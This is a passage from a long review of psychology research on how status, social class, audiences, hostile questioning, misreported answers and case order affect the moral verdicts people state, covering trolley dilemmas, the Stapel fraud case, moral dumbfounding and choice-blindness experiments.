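A simpler explanation is that people favour their own group. Someone who has just written about being respected for their competence may see a respected, competent employee as one of their own. If so, the finding belongs with those on party loyalty and has little to do with rank itself.

Bowles and Gelfand also tested gender and race. They asked 159 White Americans to judge ten kinds of misconduct by an employee named Greg, Kristen, Jamal or Latoya. White men were more lenient towards men than women, and towards White employees than Black ones, while White women treated all four about equally. Only 43 of the participants were men, or about 11 for each name, so this result needs to be repeated with a much larger sample. The experiment with the IT manager does too, because the difference between the two groups of judges was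 only just statistically significant.

Remembering high status changed whom people judged harshly in the letter-posting experiments, but it did not make them harsher or more lenient overall in either one. A study that reported only the average verdict would not show this change.

### Social class and sacrificial dilemmas

Recalling one occasion of being looked up to gives people only a brief, artificial sense of status. Social class lasts much longer, and it may affect how people answer dilemmas. Côté, Piff and Willer (2013), in *For Whom Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, argued that richer people depend less on others and so feel less empathy, which makes it easier for them to sacrifice one person to save several.

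In one study, 277 Americans considered two versions of the trolley dilemma. In one, pulling a switch diverts the trolley from five people to one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. About 69% accepted pulling the switch and 32% accepted the push. Participants also rated how well off they were now and had been as children, on a seven-point scale. The odds of accepting the push were about 50% higher for each extra point on the scale, but there was no significant difference for the switch.

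In a second study, 229 people could take up to five "experiment dollars" from one stranger. Each dollar was worth one entry in a prize draw, and for every dollar they took, three other strangers would get two dollars each. People with higher incomes took more, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.16). They also felt less sympathy for the person losing out, which statistically explained about a third of the link between income and taking.

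If a lack of empathy explains the difference between rich and poor, making people empathise should remove that difference. A third study tested this with 91 people, some of whom first wrote about how the losing stranger would feel. Another team later ran two preregistered replications. The table shows how many more dollars people took for each step up an eight-step income scale.

| Study | Participants | Without the empathy exercise | With the exercise | Effect of the exercise |
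|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91 | +0.27 | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| First repeat | 226 | +0.09 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Second repeat | 295 | +0.15 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The first repeat failed and the second was consistent with the original, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance, so it makes more sense to combine them. The combined effect of the exercise is −0.14, which is not significant. Including the original study changes it to −0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to −0.05), but of the three studies, the original is the most likely to be exaggerated by publication bias.

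The published results of the second repeat are also inconsistent. According to the article, 157 people did the empathy exercise and 138 did not, but the statistics in its last two comparisons imply that 138 did and 157 did not. Most likely the group sizes were swapped in the text. If the results were swapped instead, the second repeat contradicts the original. The data are public, so this can be checked.

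The link between higher income and taking more dollars looks somewhat firmer. Without the exercise, it was significant in the two repeats combined, with people taking 0.12 dollars more for each step up in income bracket. At that rate, people in the top bracket would take about 0.8 dollars more than people in the bottom one, out of a possible five.

### Caring more about outcomes or less about rules

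Someone who pushes the stranger may care a lot about saving five lives, or may not much mind killing one person. An ordinary dilemma cannot separate these tendencies, because choosing the utilitarian response always means rejecting the deontological one. *Process dissociation* measures the two separately.

Each dilemma comes in two versions. In an example from *Social class and moral judgment* (2024), a surgeon is asked to perform an abortion. In one version it would spare a young woman hardship, and in the other it would save her life. The method assumes that a person guided by outcomes will reject the act in the first version and accept it in the second, while a person guided by rules will reject it in both. If U is the strength of the tendency to follow outcomes and D the strength of the tendency to follow rules, then:

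**share rejected when the benefit is small = U + (1 − U) × D**

**share rejected when the benefit is large = (1 − U) × D**

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U. If someone rejects four of five acts when the benefit is small and two of five when it is large, U is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and D is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. Someone can score high on both measures or low on both.

*Social class and moral judgment* reports a study in which 2,515 German adults responded to five such pairs, with class measured by income, education and occupation. Higher-class people scored very slightly higher on U (r = 0.04) and slightly lower on D (r = −0.10). The difference therefore seems to reflect a weaker objection to harmful acts more than a greater concern for outcomes. This fits the American results, in which class was linked to pushing the stranger but not to pulling the switch.

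Empathy did not explain either link. Higher-class people did better on a test of whether people stop to question their first answer to a puzzle, and this explained most of the small difference in U. Nothing the researchers measured explained the difference in D.

These correlations are tiny. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that people one standard deviation above the mean in class would reject about 26% of the high-benefit acts, and people one standard deviation below it about 30%. The true link could be stronger, because nearly half the participants gave no usable answer about their occupation and the researchers estimated its prestige from their other answers.

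The dilemmas could also have created a false link. The five topics included abortion, animal research and border crossing, on which people have settled opinions. Someone who thinks abortion is always acceptable will accept it in both versions and get a lower D, even if they care a lot about moral rules. The researchers adjusted for religious attendance and political views, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

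If people who rate AI outputs resemble these participants, recruiting raters from a different social class would hardly change the average answer to such dilemmas. But none of the studies tested such raters, and class may matter more for questions about work, debt or welfare.

### Power, hypocrisy and the Stapel case

A much bolder claim is that power makes people hypocrites, stricter with others and more lenient with themselves. It comes from five experiments with Dutch students, published in *Psychological Science* in 2010. In one, 61 students recalled either having power or being in somebody else's power. Half of them then judged whether it is acceptable to exaggerate travel expenses. The other half rolled dice in private to win lottery tickets and reported how many they had won. Students who had recalled having power condemned the false expenses more (p = .08) but also claimed more tickets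 (p = .04).

In three further experiments, students judged how acceptable it was to speed, hide income from the tax office or keep a stolen bicycle. Those who felt powerful found these acts more acceptable for themselves than for others. Those who felt powerless did not, and in two of the experiments they were stricter with themselves than with others. In the fifth experiment, people who felt that they did not deserve their power were also stricter with themselves.

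One of the three authors was Diederik Stapel, a well-known social psychologist at Tilburg University. In 2011, three young researchers reported that they suspected him of faking data, and the university dismissed him. According to *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* (Callaway, 2011), Stapel usually designed an experiment with a colleague or student, offered to collect the data through his contacts, and returned weeks later with a file he had made up.

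The three universities where Stapel had worked set up the Levelt, Drenth and Noort committees to examine everything he had published. The committees concluded in their final report, *Falende wetenschap* (2012), that none of his co-authors had been complicit. Levelt, who chaired the coordinating committee, later wrote in a letter to *The Psychologist* that 55 of the 137 publications were fraudulent and that there was serious evidence of fraud in another 10.

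Joris Lammers, first author of the hypocrisy paper, did his doctorate under Stapel. He told Callaway that he had worked independently and collected all his dissertation data himself, and the committees' interim report did not place the dissertation under suspicion. This is reassuring about Lammers, but it doesn't settle whether the data in the 2010 paper are genuine. The interim report did not identify the fraudulent papers. The final report lists all of Stapel's publications and marks those with fraud or signs of it, so anyone who wants to rely on the paper would need to check its entry there and look for a retraction notice from the journal.

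Even papers with genuine data could have serious faults. The Levelt, Drenth and Noort committees found that researchers around Stapel had left out questionnaire items without saying so and had rounded a p-value of .056 down to .05.

The hypocrisy experiments would be weak evidence even if the data are genuine and carefully reported. Two of them had only 42 students each, spread over four conditions. For one of these, the paper reports a test with 70 degrees of freedom, but a sample of that size would give 38. This is probably a misprint, since the effect size printed beside it fits 42 students. Because the samples are so small and an author faked data elsewhere, the claim needs a large, preregistered test by other researchers.

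### When the person giving the opinion ranks high

High-ranking people do influence groups. Kakkar and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people worked on a task in small groups and then rated one another's rank and influence. Members whom the others saw as dominant had more influence on the result, and members seen as prestigious had about as much. But the ratings came after the task, so members may have seemed dominant or admirable because they had got their way. Influence over a shared task also does not necessarily extend to moral verdicts. People may accept that someone knows more than they do about engineering without accepting that anyone knows more about right and wrong.

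None of the moral conformity experiments described earlier compared an expert or a leader with an ordinary person giving the same verdict, so they do not show whether the speaker's status affects the judgements people state.

Experts and employers probably influence people in different ways. Participants who follow a professor of ethics likely do so because they think the professor has considered the question more carefully, which is informational influence. They may follow their employer because the employer can reward or punish them, which is normative influence. The employer's effect should then shrink when participants answer anonymously, while the professor's should remain.

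To test this, researchers could give three groups the same verdict, identically worded, but attribute it to an ethicist in one group, the participant's own manager in another and a stranger in the third. They could then compare these groups' answers with those of a fourth group that heard no verdict. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between the effects of two of these advisers (d = 0.2), they would need nearly 400 people per group, or about 1,600 in all.

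Researchers would also have to separate moral authority from factual knowledge. If a doctor says that it is acceptable to take a coma patient's organs, participants may agree because they trust the doctor's opinion that the patient will never wake up. The story would need to settle that fact before participants give a verdict.

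## Answering in front of an audience

A manager who offers no opinion can still affect the moral verdict an employee states if the employee thinks about how it will sound. People generally know that listeners learn something about them from their moral verdicts, so even a silent audience can change what they say.

### What listeners infer

*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tested whether people distrust someone who would sacrifice one life to save five. American participants learned how another person had answered the footbridge dilemma. That person either refused to push a stranger off the bridge, because "killing people is just wrong", or agreed to, because saving five lives is better than saving one. In the first experiment, 195 participants rated the person who refused as more moral (d = 1.10) and more trustworthy (d =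 1.07).

People risk nothing by giving somebody a high rating, so the researchers also used a *trust game*. The participant receives some money and can send any share of it to a partner. The researchers multiply the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return, so the participant gains by sending money only if the partner is trustworthy. Playing for real money, 144 participants sent 59% of it to a partner who had refused to push and 40% to one who would push (d = 0.46).

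The researchers then repeated the experiment with 740 people. About half read about the footbridge, and the rest read the version with the switch.

| Advantage of the person who refused the sacrifice | Footbridge | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Rated more moral | d = 1.42 | d = 0.23 |
| Rated more trustworthy | d = 0.89 | No significant difference |
| Received more money | d = 0.31 | No significant difference |
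| Share of participants who preferred this partner | 70% | 36% |

The footbridge answer affected ratings much more than it affected how much money people sent, perhaps partly because that amount also depends on how much risk they like to take.

Everett and colleagues suggest that people want partners who won't use them as a means to an end. Pushing the stranger uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas the person on the side track dies as a side effect of diverting it. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the related reason that someone who judges by consequences might, in some circumstances, decide to break a rule when dealing with you.

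People may also just prefer those who agree with them, and about 70% of participants would not push the stranger themselves. But the minority who would push mostly trusted both kinds of partner equally. They may have liked agreement but been wary of people who would push, with the two tendencies similar enough in strength to cancel out. For the majority, both tendencies favoured the partner who refused.

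Another entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, lists a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets. But refusing to cause harm does not always earn trust, as the title of *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) indicates. In another of Everett and colleagues' experiments, a trapped soldier begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death. The 145 participants sent more money to a partner who would kill the soldier to spare him the torture (64%) than to one who called killing wrong (51%), yet they rated the partner who would kill as less moral. The answer that makes a speaker look best therefore depends on the case and on whether the speaker wants to seem moral or trustworthy.

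### How speakers adjust

Speakers can adjust their answers to an audience only if they know what listeners will infer. *The strategic moral self* (Rom and Conway, 2018) reports seven studies of whether people know this and whether they adjust their answers. *Impression Formation and Impression Management* (Rom, 2017) describes the studies in detail. Listeners tend to see someone who rejects a sacrifice as warmer but less competent than someone who accepts it.

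In one study, participants decided whether it was acceptable to smother a baby to save other people, then predicted how warm another person would think them on a seven-point scale. Those who rejected the killing expected a rating of 5.06, and those who accepted it expected 3.40. Other participants imagined that the person rating them had misheard their answer as its opposite. In this group, those who rejected the killing expected 2.94, and those who accepted it expected 4.42. Participants were predicting what a listener would infer from the answer they heard, not simply describing themselves.

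The next studies tested whether people use this knowledge. Rom told 120 people in Germany that a study compared either the logical reasoning or the emotional competency of students on different degree courses. Those told it compared logical reasoning found causing harm for the greater good more acceptable, rating it 4.74 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.06 in the other group. Rom reports a very large effect, d = 1.70, but the published averages and standard deviations give about 0.46.

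The mention of logic might have made people think more about the number of lives at stake, so this result doesn't show that anyone was trying to make a good impression. A later study therefore asked for private answers too. Two hundred Americans imagined an interview for a scholarship from a foundation that valued either warmth or competence. The last question was a dilemma about a vaccine. On a scale where higher numbers mean more acceptance of harm, participants gave the answer they thought the interviewers wanted, the answer they would give privately and the answer they would give in the interview.

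| The foundation valued | Answer the interviewers wanted | Private answer | Answer in the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 4.60 | 5.28 | 4.37 |
| Competence | 5.64 | 5.16 | 5.40 |

The interview answers differed by about 0.45 standard deviations, while the private answers were nearly the same. Most of the adjustment came from people who wanted to seem warm, who moved 0.91 points away from their private answers. Those who wanted to seem competent moved 0.24 points, but their private answers were already closer to what they thought the interviewers wanted.

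This result looks like pure normative influence, because interviewers who say only what kind of person they are looking for provide no evidence about the dilemma itself. In the torture experiment, private answers hardly differed from public ones, perhaps because the students had heard four other opinions and been persuaded by them. But nobody in the interview study was really being interviewed, so it shows only what people think they would do. Asking the same person for a private answer and a public one also suggests to them that the two should differ.

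In *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, Lee, Sul and Kim (2018) told 24 Korean students that two experimenters in another cubicle would monitor and record their answers, and showed them the screen the experimenters would use. They told 24 others that the computer would encrypt their answers and keep them anonymous. Nobody actually watched either group. In dilemmas that involved direct bodily harm, the students who thought they were being watched gave the deontological response 64% of the time, compared with 52% for the others (d = 0.70). The two groups had answered an earlier set of dilemmas similarly.

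The students who believed they had an audience were also less confident and took longer to answer, about 3.2 seconds against 2.6. Lee and colleagues had predicted the delay, reasoning that people need time to consider how an answer will look. However, the delay might also occur because being watched makes people more careful in general. With only 24 students in each group, the true effect may well be smaller than 0.70. It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the audience and how much from the promise of anonymity.

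*Integrity and Moral Flexibility*, a study of 433 people, found that those who claimed more integrity were more inclined to adapt their answers to appear principled. People who claim integrity may not have it, and appearing principled may matter most to those who describe themselves as principled.

Speakers may know which answer looks better but overestimate how much it will improve their reputation. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) ran four preregistered studies with 2,511 people. In two of them, people expected their own public virtue to seem more principled and less driven by reputation than observers judged someone else's to be. The difference disappeared when the same participants made both judgements side by side.

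### Outrage as a signal

People who condemn someone also show their audience something about themselves. In Live Science's *The Evolution of Moral Outrage (Op-Ed)*, researchers suggest that a man may condemn sexism partly to show women that he can be trusted not to be sexist himself. On this theory, his outrage can still be sincere, and people feel outrage partly because expressing it has tended to benefit them.

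On social media, the benefit is visible as likes and shares. Brady and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users and reported in 2021 that those who received more likes and shares for outraged posts tended to express more outrage later. A scandal that lasts several days could also produce this pattern, because it gives people reasons both to post angrily and to approve of angry posts. But in two experiments by the same researchers, with 240 people in all, approval made participants more likely to choose outraged posts.

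Users may learn from likes which opinions to post, or how strongly to word them, without changing their minds about how wrong an act is. Either way, readers of the posts will see more condemnation than a private survey of the same users would find.

Some people seek this approval deliberately. *Moral grandstanding* is the use of moral talk to gain status. Grubbs and colleagues (2019) measured it in six studies of Americans by asking people about their motives, such as wanting others to admire their moral views. People who reported stronger motives of this kind also tended to seek status in other ways and to report more conflict over moral and political issues. These correlations don't show that grandstanding causes conflict, since quarrelsome people may be more willing to admit to it. Grandstanders may also sincerely believe an act is wrong but exaggerate how wrong it is to impress others.

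Del Rosario, Van Bavel and West discuss how social norms can restrain moral expression as well as inflate it. A person who posts furiously among political allies may say nothing about the same issue at work, where colleagues would find the outburst embarrassing. Neither the posts nor the silence reliably shows how wrong that person thinks the act is.

### When nobody is watching

Jordan and Rand (2019) argue in *Signaling when no one is watching* that anonymity doesn't completely stop people from adjusting their answers to impress others. In everyday life, somebody can usually find out what a person said or did, and it takes effort to check whether a particular situation is an exception. People may therefore behave out of habit as if their reputation is at stake, even when it is not.

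To test this, Jordan and Rand needed something that would affect reputation if anyone were watching. They reasoned that punishing a selfish person suggests the punisher is trustworthy, but helping someone is a stronger sign, so people who have had a chance to help gain less from condemning others. Even those who refused to help gain less, because condemning a selfish person would do little to repair their own reputations.

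In their online experiments, one player had 30 cents and could share it equally with another player. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how outraged they were at a player who kept it all. Some participants did nothing else. Others also had 30 cents of their own, which they could share with a different person. Everyone was anonymous, and no other player could reward or punish them for their answers.

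Across seven experiments with 8,440 people, outrage at a selfish act averaged 35.2 among participants who had no chance to share and 30.2 among those who had one. The difference is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but both groups were reacting to the same act.

Further experiments gave participants the option of paying 5 cents to take 15 cents from the selfish player:

| Situation | Punished when they had no chance to share | Punished when they had a chance to share |
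|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 32% | 27% |
| Another player would see the choice and decide how much money to trust them with | 39% | 30% |

The opportunity to share mattered somewhat less when participants were anonymous, though that difference could be due to chance. Anonymous participants were still willing to pay to punish.

Some participants may have misunderstood the game and thought that the other players could affect their pay. Jordan and Rand asked about this in two experiments, and the difference in outrage remained when they excluded everyone who said they had thought so.

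Another possible explanation is that people who have just kept their own 30 cents feel hypocritical condemning someone else for doing the same. To check this, Jordan and Rand invited participants from one experiment back about two weeks later and gave them all a chance to share. The original effect on anger appeared among people who shared this time, and was stronger among those who didn't. Jordan and Rand conclude that hypocrisy cannot be the whole explanation.

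This check is weaker than it looks, because some people behaved differently on the two occasions. Among people who had been able to share in the original experiment, 12% of those who shared later had refused the first time, compared with 66% of those who refused later. So even if the effect existed only among people who refused the first time, it would appear among the later sharers at about a fifth of its strength among the later refusers. It appeared at about two-fifths, and the difference between the expected and observed strength could easily be chance. For punishment, the effect among later sharers was not significant.

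Careful thought seems to offer some protection against this habit, but perhaps only when the habit costs money. In the anonymous punishment experiments, the chance to share had no significant effect on people who answered all the questions about the game's rules correctly. In the outrage experiments, where condemning someone was free, the chance to share affected more careful participants as much as the others. Answering a moral question in a survey is usually free too, so attentive participants may be just as prone to the habit as anyone else.

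Jordan and Rand acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people felt more outrage or only reported more. People who felt more outrage may also have changed the judgement they held. If people only reported more, then concern for reputation can make even an anonymous answer differ from the judgement a person holds.

The experiments also don't show the total size of that difference, because they changed only one thing that affects reputation and had no participants who were free of concern for their reputation. The five-point difference in outrage measures only the effect of that one change.

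In one of the experiments, 2,924 participants rated afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7, how concerned they had been about looking like a good person. Their concern averaged 2.74 for looking good to the experimenters, 2.87 for looking good to other people and 3.38 for looking good to themselves. A promise of anonymity might reduce the first two concerns, but it gives people no reason to worry less about how their answer makes them look to themselves.

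## Hostile questioning, argument and advice from AI

A silent audience can change the moral verdict a person states, but a conversation partner has many more ways to do so. They can demand reasons and rebut them, misquote an earlier answer, choose which case to discuss first, argue, or flatter. Someone who switches from "wrong" to "fine" during such a conversation may have heard a good reason, or the questioner may have worn them down, but the stated verdict is the same in either case.

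People who change their verdict for a good reason should give the new one again a week later, in private, to a different person, whereas people who gave in out of weariness should go back to the old one once the questioner has left. Those with a good reason should also respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones repeated equally often. Neither test is perfect, since people forget good arguments and sometimes stand by a concession to avoid looking inconsistent, but few experiments have used either.

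### Demanding reasons

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports the best-known hostile interviews. An interviewer told about 30 students at the University of Virginia a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France. They decide to have sex, use two forms of birth control, enjoy it, keep it secret, feel closer afterwards and never do it again. The interviewer asked whether this was OK and challenged anyone who said no. When students mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer pointed to the birth control, and when they said the siblings would suffer, the interviewer replied that in the story they had not.

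The share of students who said it was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% at the end, a difference of about four people. The rest still condemned it, and many eventually said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*, the "stubborn and puzzled maintenance" of a judgement without supporting reasons. It became central evidence for Haidt's theory that feelings produce moral judgements and reasons come later. If the students had condemned the siblings because of the risk of inbreeding, they should have stopped when that risk disappeared.

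This inference requires the students to have believed that nobody would get hurt. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the siblings keeping their secret, 25 to sex not damaging their relationship, and 20 to it having no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

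Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 objected to what the siblings did. Each had a printed list of five reasons to do with harm, and a sixth option for people who had no strong reason but felt that it was wrong. The interviewer challenged 19 of the 21, insisting that no harm "has occurred or will occur". None of them changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons that the 21 students picked fell from two to 0.3. Fifteen of them chose the sixth option at some point. But when the interviewer then asked, all 21 said they could not believe that there would be no bad consequences.

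Ten students had also offered their own reason, that incest breaks a moral rule. The absence of harm doesn't rebut this reason, but seven of the ten eventually said they had no strong reason.

When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction to 17 students, they all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. About a third couldn't say why they had. Most of the others said they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to assume that nobody was harmed. This resembles what Asch called distorted action, except that the students gave up their stated reasons and kept their stated verdict. Their explanations deserve some caution, because the interviewer had just caught them in a contradiction and they may have been giving way to the interviewer again.

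In a third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who really had no reason for condemning the siblings. They surveyed 53 students several times over a semester and looked for those who accepted that the siblings did no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody is harmed. Fourteen students qualified, and only four of them had condemned the siblings. In interviews, one of the four took back the condemnation, one gave up the principle, and one said he had only meant that society disapproves, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

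Dividing by all 53 students makes dumbfounding look rarer than it is, because about a third of them had approved of the siblings and so had no condemnation to defend. Among the 36 or so who condemned the siblings, four (11%) had no reason before the interviews and one (3%) had none afterwards.

### Does dumbfounding survive?

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that those last interviews put the four students under pressure to appear consistent, the kind of pressure Royzman's team blamed for the original result. They also argue that agreeing with a principle does not show that a person based their judgement on it. For example, a man who refuses to go swimming because it is too much effort might say "Exactly!" when a friend adds that the beach will be crowded, even though the crowd was not his reason.

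In their largest study, 502 people online were shown the story and a series of counterarguments. They were then asked how what the siblings did could be wrong, since it had harmed nobody. One answer they could choose was "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". The share who chose it depends on which participants are excluded for having a reason after all.

| People excluded | People left | "Wrong, but no reason" |
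|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Anyone who agreed with a principle about harm or norms (Royzman's rule) | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Only those who had also stated the principle unprompted | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| As above, but the harm principle counts only if they also applied it to boxing and contact sports | 345 | 69 (20%) |

Royzman's rule does exclude the wrong people. Of the 125 participants who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour, 66 had agreed with a principle that supposedly gave them a reason to condemn it. But the last rule is too strict. A person can object to incest because it might damage a family without objecting to boxing, where the risks are different and both fighters have trained for them.

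Some dumbfounding remains in this larger sample even under Royzman's rule. Of the 84 people the rule leaves, 59 saw nothing wrong. The other 25 condemned the siblings without accepting either principle, and nine of them admitted that they had no reason.

A later study makes it harder to say what such an admission means. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave four stories to students in China and adults in India. About half of each sample (21 of 42 and 89 of 181) chose the "no reason" answer at least once. In India, 26% chose it for somebody who pushes a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, compared with 24% for a researcher who eats meat from a corpse, 18% for the siblings and 11% for a man who steals a drug to save his wife.

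Anyone who condemns the push has an obvious reason to, because it kills a person. People who say they can't think of a reason probably haven't forgotten the death. They may be unable to explain why it matters more than saving five lives, or they may have concluded, after three rebuttals, that the death no longer counts as a reason. Their answer therefore seems to measure how they feel about their reasons after an argument, as Royzman and colleagues suspected, rather than whether they have any.

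There are other reasons to doubt that feeling alone drives these verdicts. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong's *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (2019) found that drawing people's attention to harm that could have happened made their judgements harsher. The philosophers Kronqvist and Elgabsi argue that the story presents family relations and sexuality so abstractly that it leaves people "conceptually confounded rather than dumbfounded".

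### Losing the argument but keeping the verdict

Rebutting people's reasons seldom changed their verdict in these studies, whichever explanation of dumbfounding is right. In the study of 502 people, 379 called the siblings' behaviour wrong at the start. After the counterarguments, 22 of them had moved to neutral and five to "right", or 7% in all. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's sacrificial dilemmas, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint within about a week without any counterarguments. The comparison is rough because people remember an answer better after a few minutes than after a week, but it gives no sign that the arguments had much effect.

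People do not seem to need an interviewer in the room to admit that they have no reason for a moral judgement. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), an earlier paper by McHugh's team, reports that participants admitted having no reason in 17% of responses in face-to-face interviews. In computer versions, the figures were 20% for college students and 16% for an online panel. If people made these admissions mainly to placate an interviewer, they should have made fewer in the computer versions. However, the tasks differed in other ways, and being asked repeatedly "Do you (still) think it is wrong?" in a questionnaire also puts some pressure on people.

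Mental load appears to affect people's reasons before their judgements. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a report by Haidt and Björklund that giving people a second mental task increased dumbfounding but did not change their judgements or make them easier to persuade. Haidt told Sommers (2005) that some of the students in the original study were flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said that the act was just wrong.

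Hardly anyone is undecided about incest, so the same questioning might change more verdicts on a closely balanced question, where people's answers are already less stable. People who keep their verdict but now believe they have no reason for it might also give it up eventually. None of these studies asked participants again weeks later, so they cannot show whether any did.

### Misreporting an earlier answer

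A questioner can also tell people, without arguing, that they hold the opposite of the view they stated. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did this with a trick from stage magic. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles. The others rated statements about controversies then in the Swedish news, such as that governments should not be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

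Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back, exposing reversed versions of them. A person who had agreed strongly that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now saw the same high rating next to a statement that governments should be permitted to. The experimenter asked participants to read aloud three of their answers, two of which were now to reversed statements. The experimenter checked each answer ("so you do agree that...?") and asked for an explanation.

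Participants corrected 47% of the reversed answers and accepted the rest. About 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Those who noticed something usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected a trick.

The accepted reversals moved participants' positions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Stronger opinions were harder to reverse, but even when participants had chosen 1 or 9, they left 31% of the reversals uncorrected.

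Many people then defended the view they had just rejected. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. All three agreed that 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original position at least once.

Embarrassment seems unlikely to be the main reason people left the reversals uncorrected, even though correcting one meant admitting a mistake in front of a stranger. To make correcting easier, Hall and colleagues told participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. They later revealed the trick and asked participants whether anything had felt wrong. A yes counted as a correction, so people who wanted to save face had a reason to claim they had noticed, but only about 4% of the reversals were corrected this way.

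Another explanation is that people trusted what was on the paper more than their memory. People's own handwritten marks are normally excellent evidence of what they think, and most people can find something to say for either side of a debate about surveillance. This would be informational influence from the person's own earlier self. Some participants may also have skimmed the statement the second time because the two versions looked much alike, but that doesn't explain why their arguments fitted the reversed version.

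People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at spotting reversals. In the torture experiment, strong moral conviction about torture in particular made students slightly more resistant to the group. Conviction about the specific issue may also help people spot reversals, since politically active participants noticed more of them on current controversies than on abstract principles.

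The questioner in this experiment offered no reason to change and did nothing to wear anybody down. Hall and colleagues think the reversed opinions might have lasted if nobody had revealed the trick, but they did not ask participants to rate the statements again, so we don't know whether anyone's held judgement changed. The experiment does show that a fluent defence of a verdict is poor evidence that the person held it five minutes earlier.

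### Choosing the order of cases

A questioner who quotes everyone accurately can still influence a moral judgement by choosing which case to present first. The standard demonstration uses the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley dilemma, here called Switch and Push. Most people would pull the switch but would not push the man off the footbridge.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman would rate pulling the switch 3 and pushing the man 6 if she considered each case alone, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). A questioner who wants her to condemn the switch starts with the push:

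1. She rates the push 6. It is the case on which her view is firmest.
2. The questioner moves on to the switch. Again one person dies and five live, and she has just called an act with that result very bad.
3. She can't easily say what makes the switch different, so she rates it 5.

Her verdict on the switch has changed from fairly good to fairly bad, although she has learned nothing new about it. Reversing the order would not help a questioner who wants her to accept the push. After rating the switch 3, she would still find the push appalling and rate it 6.

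Real answers follow this lopsided pattern. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reports in a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), that people who saw Push first tended to rate the two cases the same, while only about half of those who saw Switch first did. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that, in general, order affects verdicts only on acts that people normally accept, and only when a case that they normally reject comes immediately before. A questioner can therefore use order to make people stricter much more easily than more permissive.

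Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which cases were presented affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups, even though philosophers have usually met these cases before and know the arguments about them.

They also asked about the *doctrine of double effect*, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine is the standard explanation of why one may pull the switch but not push the man. Before answering, all the philosophers had seen both cases and a pair about moral luck, for example a drunk driver who kills somebody and another who gets home safely. Only the order of the cases varied from one philosopher to another. The table gives the share of philosophers who endorsed the doctrine.

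| Philosophers | Order that favours judging the cases differently | Order that favours judging them alike |
|---|---|---|
| All, by the order of Switch and Push | 62% | 46% |
| All, by the order of both pairs | 70% | 28% |
| Those with a PhD and a competence in ethics, by the order of both pairs | 62% | 29% |

Some of the philosophers here seem to have decided the cases first, influenced by the order of the cases, and then picked a principle to match, although philosophers are supposed to use principles to decide cases. A questioner could exploit this by using the order to get the verdicts and then getting the person to accept a principle that applies to many other cases.

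The evidence for an effect on principles is weaker than the evidence for an effect on verdicts, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman call it tentative. Among philosophers, the effect appeared for double effect and moral luck but not for a principle about actions and omissions, and the pattern was reversed among non-philosophers.

Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing it. This did not shrink the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, said they already had a stable opinion on it,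 or claimed expertise on it.

A change of wording also affected the same people's answers. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to prefer the certain option when the question is about how many will be saved, and the gamble when it is about how many will die, although the outcomes are identical. Philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics. Fifteen seconds of reflection is much less than the months a philosopher spends writing a paper, but more than most people get in a conversation.

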